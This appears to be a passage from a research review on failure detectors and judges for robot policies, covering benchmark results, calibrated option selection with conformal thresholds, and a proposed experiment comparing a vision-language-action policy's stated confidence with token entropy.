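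*FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen failure detectors on 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and detectors built specifically for robot failures did worse than general-purpose models. Performance was much better when a large movement of an object settled the outcome, and close to chance when the outcome depended on fine contact. Cropping the image to the relevant region raised the best detector's score by 2.3 points. The detectors judged finished attempts, which should be easier than predicting the outcome from the first image.

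A judge's error rate can also change as the policy improves. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a robot had to put an object on a tray but sometimes left it hovering. After further training of the policy, the judge accepted fewer hovering attempts in total but a larger share of those that remained, because in most of them the object was below the tray's rim, where the camera evidence was weaker. As a hypothetical example, if a policy goes from 40 failures with 10 accepted to 12 failures with 6 accepted, it has become safer, but the judge now misses half of its failures instead of a quarter.

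*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) studies a judge that chooses among a robot's options before the robot moves. A diffusion policy proposes ten action sequences, and a learned world model predicts the images each would produce. One Gemini model describes the predicted images in text, and another picks the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

Yuan and colleagues had the judge state a probability for each option. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, which led to overconfidence or to sets of options that too often left out a correct one. When the judge reasoned step by step first, it labeled almost everything ambiguous, and in some settings the robot asked for clarification nearly every time.

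Their own method separates what the user might want from which option would satisfy it. With $\theta$ for a possible intention, $\mathcal L$ for the instruction and $y$ for an option, the judge estimates both factors in

$$P(y)=\sum_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal L)$$

Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, and all ten proposals use the right hole. When asked directly, the judge strongly favours the right hole. If it instead considers each possible intention separately, with a 90% chance that the user is right-handed and a 95% chance of choosing the matching option for each intention, "none of the above" gets a probability of 0.14. A conformal threshold then determines which options remain plausible. The robot acts if only one action remains, asks the user if several options remain, and requests physical help if only "none of the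 above" is left.

In a test where a real robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins, an earlier system with an uncalibrated judge executed a wrong action in 8 of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, and the new system did so in 2 of 20. The difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 13 points, and part of the difference comes from the user's answers to the robot's questions.

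This judge receives text descriptions of predicted outcomes but not the policy's internal features or action probabilities, so its overconfidence is about its own reading of the scene. Yuan and colleagues' coverage guarantee also assumes that these descriptions are accurate. Their results show that intact language ability is not enough to make stated confidence trustworthy, but they do not measure how well a VLA could forecast its own failures.

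### Comparing stated confidence with token entropy

No study covered here compares stated confidence with token entropy on the same rollouts. The merged $\pi_0$-FAST would be a suitable policy for the test, because it still produces action tokens and can answer some questions. An experiment could run as follows:

1. Run 500 rollouts on each of the three LIBERO suites and pause the simulator at fixed steps, for example 0, 50 and 100.
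2. At each pause, record the entropy and probabilities of the next action's tokens.
3. In a separate pass that does not affect the robot, ask for a percentage and for a yes-or-no answer, and record $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$.
4. Put the same questions to the original PaliGemma, with the same images and instruction.
5. Compute the AUROC of every score within each task, using only rollouts still running at that step. Then fit a Platt curve for each score on half of the rollouts and compare Brier scores on the other half with a constant forecast.

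PaliGemma is the control for introspection. If its answers predict the policy's failures as well as the policy's own answers do, the policy is only judging the scene, as any outside model could. If the policy's answers predict them better, they may reflect something about the policy itself, although its robot training could also have made it a better judge of these scenes. Asking a second policy trained on the same data the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

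At the success rates Aissi and colleagues report, the merged policy would fail about 194 times on Spatial, 135 on Goal and 101 on Object. With that many failures, an uninformative score at the first step would have an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03 on each suite. The experiment could detect a difference in AUROC of about 0.08 between stated confidence and entropy, or a smaller one if the two scores are positively correlated.
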